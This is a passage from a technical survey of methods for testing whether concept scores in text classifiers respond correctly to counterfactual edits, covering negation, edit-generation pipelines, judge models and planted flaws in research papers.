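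When an editor deletes one of two pieces of evidence from a text, the right change in score also depends on how the scorer combines evidence. Irvin and colleagues label a report positive for an observation if at least one mention of it is positive, whatever the other mentions are. Under this rule, cutting one of two complaints about the wait should not change the slow service score. Ludan and colleagues instead score mixed evidence as 0. In "the starters came at once, but the main course took an hour", deleting the clause about the starters should therefore raise their slow service score from 0 to +1. If one positive mention is enough, the score was already 1 and should not change.

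Some concepts also entail others. Feng and colleagues mention that smoking status has many related concepts, including whether the patient has quit and the broader concept of substance use. Adding "smokes daily" to a doctor's note should raise the scores for both smoking and substance use. Deleting it should lower the smoking score, but the substance use score should stay high if the note also records heavy drinking. Irvin and colleagues' "No Finding" label is an extreme case. It is positive only if no disease is positive or uncertain, so it must stop being positive when any disease is added to a clean report. When one concept entails another, an edit can be a target edit for both, and a change in the second score is then not a failure of selectivity.

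Rewriting "the pasta was not good" as "the pasta was bad" should slightly raise a graded score for bad food, even if the editor intended a placebo edit, because "bad" is a stronger claim than "not good". A present/absent score can reasonably stay the same. In a study by Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues (2024), *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives*, 78 people placed phrases such as "not good" and "really really bad" on scales running from one adjective to its opposite. They placed negated adjectives on the opposite side from the plain adjective but nearer the middle than its antonym, and their answers for negated adjectives varied more. A second group of 55 people, who received no feedback on their interpretations, showed the same pattern.

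The effect of negation also depends on the word being negated. In the ratings that Kiritchenko and Mohammad collected, "good" (0.556) and "better" (0.486) had similar scores, but "never good" scored −0.542 and "never better" scored +0.666. Inserting negations automatically would therefore strengthen the concept in some edits meant to deny it.

Moving a negation instead of adding one is a useful precaution. *CONDAQA* (2022), a reading-comprehension dataset about negation, includes edits that change what a negation applies to. Changing "the waiter was slow but not rude" to "the waiter was rude but not slow" should lower the score for slow service and raise the score for rudeness. Both versions contain the same words, so a scorer that reacts only to the presence of "not" will get this wrong.

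### Declaring the expected response in advance

In these cases it is easy to explain away a surprising result, which is a good reason to fix the expected response first. *Beyond Accuracy*, by Ribeiro and colleagues, introduced CheckList, an influential version of this practice for testing language software. CheckList has three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known answers. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output, such as replacing one place name with another in a tweet about an airline. A directional expectation test makes a change that should push the output in a particular direction, or at least not in the opposite one.

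The last two types come from metamorphic testing in software engineering, which checks the relation between two outputs when the correct output for either is unknown, so they work on unlabelled texts. Ribeiro and colleagues also accept more than one answer when the wording allows it. For "The food is not poor", a model passes if it predicts either positive or neutral.

Their directional tests, though, are weak measures of responsiveness. One test adds "You are lame." to a tweet, and the model fails only if its sentiment score rises by more than 0.1. A program that gave every tweet the same score would pass this test and every invariance test, and only the minimum functionality tests would catch it. A test of concept scores needs to require that the score move in the right direction by at least a minimum amount.

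*Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak et al., 2025) applied software testing to in-context learning, where a language model learns a task from its prompt. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat et al., 2026), a tool for checking language models that judge other systems' answers, specifies each test in more detail. For each type of edit, it specifies what the edit changes, when it applies, how the tool generates and validates it, and whether the verdict should stay the same or move in a stated direction. The built-in catalogue has 16 types of edit that should leave the verdict unchanged and 7 that should make it worse.

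The conditions for applying an edit prevent some unfair failures. MAWILE doesn't degrade an answer that already has the lowest grade, because its grade can't go any lower. Similarly, a test of a concept score would delete mentions of slow service only from reviews that contain them. The conditions can also depend on what the judge is supposed to measure. In a sample audit of 250 conversations, the planning model left out edits that change an answer's length, because the grading instructions included depth and a longer answer might deserve a higher grade.

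In that audit, the judge gave grades from 1 to 10. Hassell and colleagues counted a one-point change as no change when the grade should have stayed the same, but counted any decrease as a success when the grade should have fallen. A one-point drop would therefore pass both kinds of test. A stricter design would use the same threshold for both, set above the variation between repeated runs on the unedited text. MAWILE measures this variation but does not require a decrease to exceed it.

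Across three judges and two edit-writing models, the judges detected between 47% and 69% of the degradations on this dataset. Switching the edit-writing model changed detection rates by an average of 7.5 percentage points across the datasets where Hassell and colleagues measured them, compared with only 0.5 points for edits that should change nothing. The instruction "make the answer worse" evidently leaves a lot of room for interpretation, as would "make the service prompt", so a declaration should also specify how strong the edit must be.

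MAWILE's judges resemble prompted concept scorers, but each judge gives one overall verdict, while a bottleneck model scores every concept. The declaration for a bottleneck model would therefore need an expected response for each concept's score. If an edit deleted the wait from the pasta review, the declaration would list a fall from 1 to 0 for slow service and no change for good food or high prices. If the model also scored poor service, that score should fall too, because the wait was the only complaint about the service.

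## Writing edits that change only one concept, and checking them

Stating the expected response does not help if the edit also changes something else, for example by making the food sound better along with the service. Researchers reduce this risk by limiting how much of the text the editor can change, checking the edited text, or both.

### Free rewriting by people and language models

CEBaB's crowdworkers chose their own wording, and their edits nearly always changed the intended aspect. But CEBaB's labels cover only four aspects, so they can't show whether anything else changed. Klein had two language models check 210 CEBaB pairs in which the food label changed but the service label did not. Qwen3-32B classified 32% of the pairs as having a major change to some other part of the meaning, and gpt-oss-120b classified 22% that way.

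Human rewriting is also slow and expensive. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT instead in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*. Their prompt names the concept to change, its new value and the concepts to hold fixed. The researcher chooses the fixed concepts by drawing a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Concepts that influence both the target concept and the text (confounders) stay fixed, while concepts through which the target concept influences the text (mediators) may change.

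Gat and colleagues tested these edits by feeding them to five sentiment classifiers and comparing the resulting changes in predicted star rating with those produced by CEBaB's human edits. The average error was 0.32 for ChatGPT without examples and 0.30 with three examples. A much smaller model trained on human edits did slightly better, at 0.28. Using a different review that already had the desired value, instead of an edit, gave 0.52 at best. ChatGPT's edits therefore affected the classifiers in much the same way as people's edits. This doesn't show that the edits change only one concept, because the effects would also match if both people and ChatGPT made the whole review more positive when changing the service from bad to good.

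Some side effects occur only when a language model makes the edit. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o corrects typos even when told to change nothing but the target attribute. To measure the effect, they added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite reviews to switch the opening letter from a vowel to a consonant or the reverse. They scored the texts with a reward model, which grades responses for use in training language models. Although the opening letter should not affect the score, one review rose from −7.6 to −5.6 when GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, because GPT-4o also corrected its typos.

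Their remedy is to rewrite twice. Write R(x, 1) for a rewrite of text x that has the concept and R(x, 0) for one that lacks it. If x has the concept, the effect of the concept on a score s is

s(R(R(x, 0), 1)) − s(R(x, 0))

The comparison leaves out the original and uses only the two rewrites, both of which have had their typos corrected. When GPT-4o rewrote the review above to begin with a vowel again, the grade stayed at −5.6, so the estimated effect was zero. In another review, GPT-4o changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend" to get an opening vowel, and the second rewrite began with "My ex-girlfriend". Both rewrites include the break-up, so it cancels out too.

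Rewriting twice removes side effects from the comparison if they are the same in both directions and add the same amount to the score whatever the rest of the text contains. General polishing may meet these conditions, but the side effects that matter most for concept scores probably don't. A model that rewrites a review to say the service was slow may also make the reviewer sound irritated, while one that rewrites it to say the service was prompt may add some warmth. Rewriting twice doesn't remove these changes, because they depend on the direction of the rewrite.

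### Replacing only named phrases

Klein's method for product reviews gives the editing model much less freedom. The tested concept was negative sentiment, and the nuisances were negation words and references to the writer, such as "I" and "my". For each review, gpt-oss-120b proposed phrase replacements, such as "fails" for "doesn't work". A program then found each phrase by exact string match and replaced it, so every other word stayed the same. The model could decline if no natural edit was available. The program also used a word list to check that the nuisance had appeared or disappeared, rejected edits that changed more than 35% of the words, and required the length to stay about the same. Klein developed the prompts on 100 reviews per nuisance and froze them before the full run.

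Replacing a phrase can change the meaning of the text around it, even when the other words stay the same. Klein used fixed rules to swap the names of religious and sexual groups in online comments, as a nuisance edit for a toxicity score. Two judge models both accepted only 13% of the swaps in one direction and 29% in the other. The rest failed mostly because the swap changed a claim about the group. For example, a comment that a baker discriminated against a gay couple becomes a different accusation when the couple is straight. Phrase replacement works better for attributes that only a few words express. When a language model swapped the pronouns, gendered nouns and first names in biographies of surgeons and nurses, both judges accepted 93% of the edits.

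### Proposing edits until one passes

Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, allow free rewriting but reject edits that fail a test. They want to map how a language model's judgements of different concepts depend on one another, and for this they need texts with unusual combinations of concepts. Each edit goes through the following steps:

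1. The model scores the current text on every concept. (The score records which of the possible labels the concept supports, if any.)
2. The model rewrites the text to strengthen or weaken one concept's support for a label, with an instruction to keep the other concepts fixed.
3. The model scores the new text.
4. A program accepts the new text if the target score changed as requested and at most one or two other scores changed.
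5. If the program rejects the text, the model receives the reason and tries again, up to five times.

Each original text starts a chain of such edits that runs for 11 rounds. In one example, the model has to weaken light sensitivity in "I feel a strong headache that gets worse in the light". It proposes "I feel a strong headache since this morning", which removes the light sensitivity and keeps the headache, but also adds when the headache began. The program cannot detect this addition because time of onset is not on the list of concepts.

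An edit test would need a stricter rule than allowing two other scores to change. The models found only four or five concepts for diagnosing diseases and for judging film reviews, so two would be at least half of the other scores. Texts late in a chain are also poor ones to pair with the original, since each accepted step can bring in new changes. But allowing no changes would reject many good edits when there are many concepts. If a checker wrongly reports a change 5% of the time for each of 19 other concepts, and these errors are independent, a perfect edit passes only 38% of the time (0.95¹⁹). Rechecking flagged concepts, perhaps with a person, would be better than ignoring a fixed number of flags.

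### Generating both texts from a causal model

In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) generate both the original text and its counterfactual from the same causal model, whereas the methods above all start from a finished text. They choose the concepts, specify which concepts affect which, and give each one an equation that computes its value from its causes plus a random noise term. To produce an original text, they draw concept values from these equations, pick a persona and a narrative template, and have GPT-4o write a text that fits them all. To produce the counterfactual, they set one concept to a new value, recompute the concepts that depend on it with the same noise, and have GPT-4o write again with the same persona and template. They also turn off the randomness in GPT-4o's word choice so that it can't add other differences between the texts.

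There are three datasets, with 932 to 1,317 pairs each and texts of more than 300 words on average:

- conversations in which a hospital's HR staff interview its nurses, for predicting whether the nurse will experience violence at work
- forum posts about symptoms, for telling migraine, sinusitis and influenza apart
- personal statements from job applicants, for rating their quality

In the nurse interviews, the equation for the department is

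department = round(0.5 × gender + 0.4 × race + 0.4 + noise)

with gender 1 for men and 0 for women, race 0 for African American nurses, and departments numbered from 0 to 3. One example has James, an African American nurse in psychiatry (department 2). A noise term of 0.8 would produce this, since 0.5 + 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.7, which rounds to 2. If the nurse is a woman, the sum falls to 1.2, which rounds to 1, the intensive care unit. The counterfactual interview is indeed with a woman in intensive care. Changing the gender has changed the department as well.

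Every concept has a recorded value in both texts, so each concept score can be tested against an expected response. Here, the scores for gender and department should change, while those for age and race should not. But the texts also differ in ways the recorded values don't cover. James first trained as a registered nurse and later became a licensed practical nurse, whereas his counterpart trained as a practical nurse from the start because she wanted to enter the field quickly. The interviewer also asks some questions in a different order. A score for career changes could reasonably differ between the two texts, even though the causal model doesn't imply a difference.

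The text may also fail to express a recorded value. Human annotators judged 94.2% of the values to be stated or inferable on average, but only 84.7% in the personal statements. If a personal statement gives no sign of the applicant's gender, "unknown" is the correct answer, but a test that relies on the record would count it as an error.

Toker and colleagues built the LIBERTy datasets to compare methods for estimating how much a concept affects a classifier's prediction. Estimates based on edits by another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had an average error of 0.55 and ranked two concept changes correctly by effect 49% of the time, which is about chance. Estimates based on similar texts found with a fine-tuned model had an error of 0.34 and ranked the changes correctly 74% of the time. Gat and colleagues had found the opposite on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues explain that CEBaB's reference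 texts are human edits, which language models imitate well, while LIBERTy's follow equations that the editing model isn't given.

When Toker and colleagues analyzed the classifiers themselves, they found that models without task-specific training often reacted weakly to demographic changes. When gender changed in the nurse interviews, GPT-4o's predictions moved by 0.594, compared with a true effect of 1.271 in the causal model. The researchers suspect that safety training is responsible, but it can't be the full explanation, because GPT-4o reacted *more* strongly to race than it should have under the causal model (0.724 against 0.484).

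The poor result for edits on LIBERTy is not evidence against using them to test concept scores. An edit that changed James's gender but left him in psychiatry would lose marks on LIBERTy for ignoring the effect of gender on department, yet it is the right nuisance edit for testing the department score. It makes sense to let dependent concepts change when estimating the total effect of gender on a prediction, but a test of whether a score tracks one concept should hold the others fixed, except where the target concept entails them.

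Holding everything fixed may also be easier for language models. Toker and colleagues tried four prompts on the personal statements:

| Instruction to the editing model | Average error | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| Name only the change | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Hold all other concepts fixed | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Hold confounders fixed | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Hold confounders fixed and mention mediators | 0.57 | 0.54 |

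They call the last prompt the best and use it in their main experiments, but holding everything fixed does better on their own averages. This is surprising, because mediators do change in the reference texts. Perhaps Gemini was poor at guessing how much they should change.

### Minimal edits and natural ones

Changing one concept while holding the others fixed can make a text implausible. Suppose a text says that James is 43 and has been a nurse for ten years. If an editor changes only his age, to 24, the text implies that he started nursing at 14. A scorer that then gives a less confident score for his age or experience is not necessarily wrong, so the tester should leave out such edits.

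In an example from Reber and colleagues, a reviewer calls a film the worst movie and gives it "a 2 instead of a 1". After GPT-4o's edit, the reviewer calls it the best movie but still gives it a 2. Smaller automatic edits can fail even more plainly. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) shows one that was supposed to turn a positive review of a video game negative. It replaced "Unfortunately" with "Fortunately" in a sentence about having to rent a console. The new sentence sounded odd, and the review was still positive.

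Howard and colleagues therefore argued for looser edits. They had a language model trained on text with the opposite sentiment write a new sentence that reused the original's main nouns. For the game review, it wrote that the reviewer "can't recommend it for ps2 or xbox", which is natural and clearly negative, but the original never mentioned an Xbox. Training sentiment classifiers on such texts improved their accuracy on most test sets more than training on the minimal automatic edits did. The added Xbox is harmless in training data, but in a test of concept scores, each added detail could itself change the score.

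Another problem is that a language model asked for the smallest possible edit may change too little. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had seven models predict people's incomes from age and education, then change those facts to flip their own predictions. On average, 97% of the changes worked when the prompt gave no instruction about size, but only 36% worked when it asked for the smallest change that would flip the prediction. The models were editing two facts in a fixed template and had to guess their own behaviour, so the figures do not carry over to reviews. But an editor told to change as little as possible could easily stop too soon in a review as well, for example by shortening a wait from an hour to 40 minutes. A better instruction would be to change everything that bears on the target concept and nothing else.

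### Checking edits with blind judges

Klein checked edits with two judge models, gpt-oss-120b and a model from the Qwen family. Each judge saw the two texts in random order and was not told which had been edited or which attribute was supposed to change. The judges reported whether the target and the nuisance were the same in both texts, whether each text was fluent, and whether anything else in the meaning differed. Klein accepted a nuisance edit only if both judges found that the target was unchanged, the nuisance had changed, there was no other major change of meaning, and the edit had not made the text less fluent. For product reviews, the word list decided whether the nuisance had changed, because the judges had missed real changes in a pilot. For these reviews, both judges also had to find the opinion equally strong in both texts.

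Klein checked the judges against CEBaB's human labels on 529 pairs, deliberately including all 89 edits that had failed according to the majority of the human labellers. gpt-oss-120b agreed with the human majority on whether an aspect was the same in both texts 92% of the time, about as often as a single human labeller did (90% to 91%). Qwen3-32B agreed less often (77% to 84%), mostly because it reported changes that people had not. The two-judge rule rejected 84% of the failed edits, but it also rejected half of the correct ones. Of the pairs it accepted, 94% were correct according to the human labels, compared with 83% of all the pairs.

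The 94% depends on how many edits were faulty before filtering. Klein's filter kept about 220 of the 440 correct edits and about 14 of the 89 failed ones, so about 220 of the 234 edits it kept were correct. If half of the original edits had been faulty, only 76% of those kept would have been correct. A researcher with a worse editing model therefore can't assume that the filter would leave as high a share of correct pairs.

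Human labels exist only for the restaurant reviews. For the other texts, Klein took edits that both judges had accepted, added a known error to each, and had the judges check the edits again. The table shows the share that both judges still accepted. Each figure is based on 50 edits.

| Planted error | Negation edits | First-person edits | Gender edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 92% | 94% |
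| Opinion reversed | 6% | 8% | – |
| Opinion made stronger or weaker | 16% | 18% | – |
| Occupation changed | – | – | 0% |
| Gender cues mixed | – | – | 18% |
| Words garbled | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Minor fact changed | 70% | 88% | 52% |

The judges caught most of the errors that would ruin a test of sentiment or occupation, but they let through most changes to minor facts, which the rule was designed to allow. Such changes would be a problem for a bottleneck model. The price of a dish is a minor fact when the tested concept is slow service, but it may be the text's only evidence about high prices. Judges of edits for a bottleneck model should therefore answer a question about every concept the model scores.

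The two judges often disagreed. Their agreement on which edits to accept, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from 0.06 to 0.55. Qwen was much stricter and often rejected harmless synonym swaps. On the biographies, it accepted 60% of the placebo edits, while gpt-oss-120b accepted 97%. But Qwen's strictness helped catch edits in which the opinion had become stronger or weaker. gpt-oss-120b alone accepted 58% to 68% of these, so the low figures for that error in the table are mostly due to Qwen.

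Negation edits were sometimes faulty even after both judges had accepted them. Klein had two other models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1, read 100 accepted edits of product reviews. They rated 12% to 22% of the negation edits as wrong, compared with 2% to 14% of the first-person edits. An edit counted as wrong if it changed the opinion, its strength or a fact, or broke the text. Of the edits that added a negation, they rated 24% to 28% as wrong. A typical fault was replacing "one-of-a-kind" with "not ordinary", which is fainter praise.

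Better prompts might not solve this, because many sentences may have no paraphrase that adds or removes a negation and keeps the opinion exactly as strong. "Not good" and "bad", for example, differ in strength. A small change in a sentiment score after such an edit may therefore be correct.

### When one model writes, checks and scores

A more basic problem with the counterfactual chains, which Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues acknowledge, is that the same language model writes the edits and scores the concepts, and its scores determine which edits are accepted. This matters less for their purpose, which is to describe how that model interprets the texts. But it would make an edit test meaningless, because the program accepts an edit only if the target score moves as requested.

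Suppose a scorer detects only 60% of real changes to slow service. If its misses are independent, a writer with one attempt and five retries will get an accepted edit for 99.6% of texts (1 − 0.4⁶). The score moves the right way in every accepted pair, so the measured success rate is 100%. Retries can also push the edits towards the scorer's mistakes. If the slow service score really measures general displeasure, the writer will keep getting feedback that the service still seems slow until it makes the whole review more cheerful. The program's limit on changes in other scores won't reliably catch this, because those scores come from the same model.

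The scorer should therefore not influence which edits enter the test. Klein's design meets this condition, because the scores came from readouts of two other models and played no part in the judges' decisions. However, gpt-oss-120b both wrote and judged the product-review edits. It accepted 90% of the negation edits, while Qwen accepted 61%. This gap does not necessarily reflect a bias towards its own edits, because gpt-oss-120b also accepted more of the human-written CEBaB edits than Qwen did (69% against 44%).

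Using the scorer to write the edits can inflate its results even if someone else checks them. A model asked to add slow service to a restaurant review will tend to use phrases it associates with slow service, such as "we waited forever", and will probably recognise them when it scores the text. It could do well on its own edits and still miss complaints that real diners word differently. Edits written by people or by a different model would be a harder test.

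Using a judge from another developer helps, but its verdicts can still differ widely from people's. *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared the verdicts of 15 judge models with those of 90 people on edits that five language models wrote to flip a text's label. Judges from a different model family that had not been fine-tuned on the dataset came closest to the human results most often. Even the best judges differed from people by an average of 22.78 percentage points in the share of edits they judged successful. Judges from different families also shared some errors. For one set of film-review edits by Qwen2.5-7B, people found that 62% of the 45 they read had flipped the sentiment. Qwen2.5-7B and Phi4, which comes from another developer, both put the share at 86%.

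Agreement among several models is therefore weak evidence that the edits are good, and some human checking is still necessary. *iFlip* (2026), which refines edits using repeated feedback, uses both a user study and three judge models from different developers to assess the same aspects of quality. Klein's published code samples 25 pairs for each dataset and type of edit, for people to label without knowing which text was edited. A sample of that size can reveal a common fault but can't rule out an occasional one. If people found no faults in 25 randomly chosen pairs, the true fault rate could still be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence. With 100 faultless pairs, the limit falls to 3%.

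## Scores that stay still when the evidence changes

If readers agree that an edit removed a complaint about slow service, the slow-service score should fall. When it doesn't, a common reason is that the edit used a negation and the scorer responded to the words around the "not". Scorers that compare embeddings are especially prone to this.

### Negation in embeddings

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, measured how close embedding models place a sentence to its negation. Cao started with pairs of English sentences that people had rated for similarity, and rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. A program then negated the first sentence of each pair, for example turning "The horse is white" into "The horse is not white". Cao compared the first sentence's cosine similarity to its partner with its cosine similarity to its negation. Cosine similarity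 is the dot product of two embeddings after each is scaled to length 1.

Among pairs that people had rated below 0.2, the sentence was closer to its negation than to its partner in 99.27% of cases, averaged over the models, as expected for partners that had little in common with it. But the negation was still closer in 51.57% of cases when the rating was between 0.6 and 0.8, the range for sentences that are roughly equivalent but differ in something important, and in about 23% of cases when the rating was above 0.8. For example, people gave "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" a rating of 0.96. The model bge-large-en-v1.5 gave these two a similarity of 0.89, but gave the first sentence and its negation 0.94.

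A concept score compares a text with a short phrase, not with its own negation, so these figures don't translate directly. If the embeddings of a text x and its edited version x′ have length 1 and cosine similarity c, the distance between them is √(2 − 2c). The score for a phrase whose embedding also has length 1 can then change by at most that amount:

|s_k(x′) − s_k(x)| ≤ √(2 − 2c)

With c = 0.94 the limit is 0.35, which is more than the full range of a scorer whose outputs all lie between 0.2 and 0.4. High similarity between the two versions therefore doesn't guarantee that the score will stay still. But the score would change by nearly 0.35 only if the negation moved the text's embedding almost directly away from that of the phrase "slow service". That seems unlikely, because "the service was not slow" has the same topic as the phrase and contains both of its words. Cao concludes that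 topic and syntax affect these models' embeddings more than negation does.

A developer could subtract the text's similarity to "prompt service" from its similarity to "slow service". This would remove the effect of the shared topic, but it wouldn't help if "not slow" were still closer to "slow" than to "prompt".

Readouts trained on similarities can pick up the same weakness. In the method of Sun and colleagues, a review that denies slow service could get nearly as high a training target for slow service as one that complains about it. Their correction step sets that target to 0 in positive reviews, which would hide the problem there, but it wouldn't help with a negative review such as "The service was not slow, but the food was awful".

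Cao's remedy reweights the entries of the embedding without changing the embedding model. For sets of three texts (an original, a paraphrase and a negation), Cao calculates how much entry k adds to the original's similarity to the paraphrase, minus how much it adds to the original's similarity to the negation. The average of this difference, v_k, is large for entries that help distinguish negations from paraphrases. Each entry gets a weight proportional to exp(a·v_k), so a larger a favours those entries more strongly. The weighting significantly improved performance on simple and complex negation tasks. Cao recommends it only for tasks that depend on negation, since it plays down topic information that other tasks need. Concept scores need both topic and negation information, because the scorer has to distinguish service from food and slow from not slow.

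### Language models and negated questions

A prompted language model reads the question and the text together, so it could in principle handle negation much better. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any city except Madrid is a correct answer to the second question. The pairs came from six existing datasets covering facts, logical reasoning and pictures, and expressed negation with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means".

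When a model had answered the plain question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one in 37.4% to 71.1% of cases, depending on the model. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52.0% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 39.7%. When the models did change their answers, the new answer was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city.

To find out why, Yoon and colleagues examined the internal computations of several open models, mainly Gemma 3 12B. They found that a negation has three effects:

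- Attention heads (components that carry information between words) that retrieve the original answer become less active.
- Other heads add more information about the kind of answer required, such as a city.
- Certain neurons promote a favourite answer of that kind, such as Paris.

The model tends to favour the same answer whatever the original answer was. It therefore handles negation by weakening the original answer and strengthening the one it favours, whereas people, roughly as Yoon and colleagues describe it, work out what to exclude and then choose from the rest. The model's method fails if it weakens the original answer too little or if the original answer is the one it favours.

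In the failures examined, the negation still affected the model, but too weakly to change its answer. One head's attention to the words that identify the answer (such as "Spain") fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model changed its answer, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it repeated itself. Doubling the negation's effect on 256 selected neurons made the model give a different answer in 41% of the failures. Models were also more likely to repeat an answer when they had been confident in it originally, although how much more likely varied between models.

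Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, also found that a negation can affect a model's preference even when the model still answers wrongly. They gave six open models sentences to complete, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and checked which of two answers each model preferred. The models chose correctly for 92% to 97% of the plain sentences but for only 45% to 58% of the negated ones, where guessing would get 50%. Yet adding the negation shifted the model's preference towards the right answer in 95% to 98% of the pairs of plain and negated sentences.

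However, they explain the failures differently. In their account, the middle layers process the negation correctly, but attention in the later layers promotes words associated with the negated concept, such as "frog", and overrides the negation. Restricting attention in those later layers raised accuracy on negated sentences to 64–69%. They also found that building a representation of the whole phrase "not an amphibian" mattered more than suppressing "amphibian", whereas Yoon and colleagues put more weight on suppression. The two groups used different models and prompts, so both could be right about the cases they studied.

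An edit test changes a passage and then asks the same question about it, which neither study did. Yoon and colleagues negated the question and left any accompanying text or picture unchanged. In many of their questions, the negation also competes with a fact that the model has memorized well. A restaurant review would rarely create this conflict, because a model usually hasn't memorized how slow the service was there.

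Some of the repeated answers could also be reasonable guesses at what the questioner meant. Hardly anyone wants to know what is *not* the capital of Spain, so a helpful person might assume a typing error and answer "Madrid". Yoon and colleagues had a model check that each negated question was grammatical and unambiguous, but told it not to reject a question for being unusual.

The results apply more directly to concepts whose definitions contain a negation. A question such as "Did the reviewer not have to wait?" is prone to the errors that Yoon and colleagues describe, so "Was the service prompt?" is safer.

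### Negated passages

CONDAQA, the reading-comprehension dataset on negation, comes closer to an edit test because its questions stay fixed while the passage changes. According to *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025), crowdworkers edited each passage in three ways. They reworded the negated sentence without changing its meaning, changed which part of it was negated, or removed the negation. A model gets credit for consistency only if it answers a question correctly for every version being compared.

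In *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026), Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, one of several small models tested, answered 58.9% of all questions correctly. It was right about both the original passage and the reworded one for 62.5% of questions, but about both the original and the version with a different part negated for only 30.1%. When the edit removed the negation, the figure was below 30%. If the two answers were independent and each had a 58.9% chance of being right, both would be right about 35% of the time. The lower figures suggest that the model often kept its old answer when the passage no longer supported it.

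Training can improve consistency. Tan and Blanco further trained RoBERTa-large, an older and smaller model, to predict whether the next sentence of a Wikipedia article contains a negation, then trained it on CONDAQA. Its consistency on edits that changed what was negated was 46.0%, compared with 26.8% without the Wikipedia training. This is encouraging for trained readouts. The results probably understate how well prompted scorers can do, since developers can use far more capable models than Llama 3.2 3B.

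The form of the negation also matters. Llama 3.2 3B was right 56.4% of the time when the negation was a prefix or suffix, as in "unable", 60.5% when it was a single word such as "not", and 67.5% when it was a phrase such as "no longer". RoBERTa-large without the extra training also did worst on prefixes and suffixes, but did best on single words. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) also reports very different accuracy depending on whether the same negation is written as a prefix or as "not". An edit test that only inserts "not" is therefore weak evidence about how a scorer will handle "inattentive waiters" or "unhurried service".

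### Planted flaws in research papers

An edit can also change a concept without negation, by breaking the link between a claim and its evidence. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, did this to 133 papers from leading AI and language-processing conferences, then had automatic reviewers assess them.

First, GPT-4o-mini extracted each paper's main findings, the conclusions behind them and the results behind those conclusions. It then created up to three flawed versions of the paper, each by a different method:

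- Misstate a finding, for example by presenting a correlation as a cause or leaving out a condition.
- Add an unsupported result to a conclusion. In one case, a reported gain of 5% acquired "an even greater improvement of 7%".
- Weaken or negate a result while leaving the conclusion that depends on it. In one table, a consistency score of 0.907 became 0.807.

This produced 391 flawed versions. Dycke and Gurevych also made 540 neutral versions, which they used much like placebo edits. The neutral edits switched between active and passive voice or American and British spelling, introduced small language errors, or rearranged the layout. They changed slightly more text on average than the flawed edits, so the amount of rewriting can't explain a stronger response to the flaws.

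Nine of the twelve reviewers were general models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, with either a generic prompt or one containing the conference's guidelines. Another split the work among several specialised model roles, and the last two were models fine-tuned on peer reviews. Dycke and Gurevych compared each review of an edited paper with the same reviewer's review of the original on the number of comments related to soundness, the share of positive statements, and the overall score. If a reviewer detects the flaws, these measures should change more for the flawed versions than for the neutral ones.

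None of the twelve showed a significant difference on any measure after correction for the number of tests. DeepSeek-14B with the generic prompt came closest, with a corrected p-value of 0.068 for its share of positive statements.

A non-significant result doesn't prove that there was no response, but the estimated differences were small. Dycke and Gurevych divided the difference between the average effects of flawed and neutral edits by the standard deviation for neutral edits, then averaged over the three measures. The results ranged from 0.018 to 0.126 across reviewers. With 391 and 540 edits, the standard error of such a difference is roughly √(1/391 + 1/540) ≈ 0.07 if the edits are independent, so a response of half a standard deviation would very likely have been detected.

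Dycke and Gurevych built an artificial "oracle" to check that their measures could detect a response. It paraphrased GPT-4o-mini's review of the original paper and, for flawed versions only, added a comment about the planted flaw and lowered the score. Its difference was 1.702, and it was significant on all three measures. This confirms that the measures work when a review mentions the flaw. But the oracle was told about each flaw, so its success doesn't show how visible the flaws were.

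Three researchers with experience of reading academic papers checked 92 of the flawed versions. They judged that 90.2% of the edits harmed the paper's soundness and that 79.4% changed only what they needed to, but their agreement on whether an edit harmed soundness was low (0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They also saw the edits highlighted, next to a summary of the paper's reasoning. Dycke and Gurevych did not have people review the flawed papers without this help, so it's unclear how many of the flaws an ordinary human reviewer would have caught.

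Some reviewers may never have received the flawed passage, because Dycke and Gurevych removed appendices and cut off the end of any paper longer than a model can use effectively. They suspect this hurt Phi-4's performance, since it has a small context window.

The paper argues that a reviewer that fails under these controlled conditions will also fail on real papers. This seems too strong, because real papers can contain much more obvious flaws than a single altered claim. The reviewers are models from 2023 to 2025, and today's models may do better.

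The biggest difference between reviewing and concept scoring is the task. A reviewer has to comment on everything in a paper, and may reasonably focus on weak experiments or limited novelty. A concept scorer answers a direct question, such as whether the conclusions go beyond the results. But the judges that Chen and colleagues asked directly about individual claims still missed most of the relevant changes. Dycke and Gurevych's study is most worrying for concepts that require comparing distant parts of a long text, such as "internally consistent". It has little bearing on whether a scorer can spot an hour's wait in a short review.

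### Reversing the criterion instead of the text

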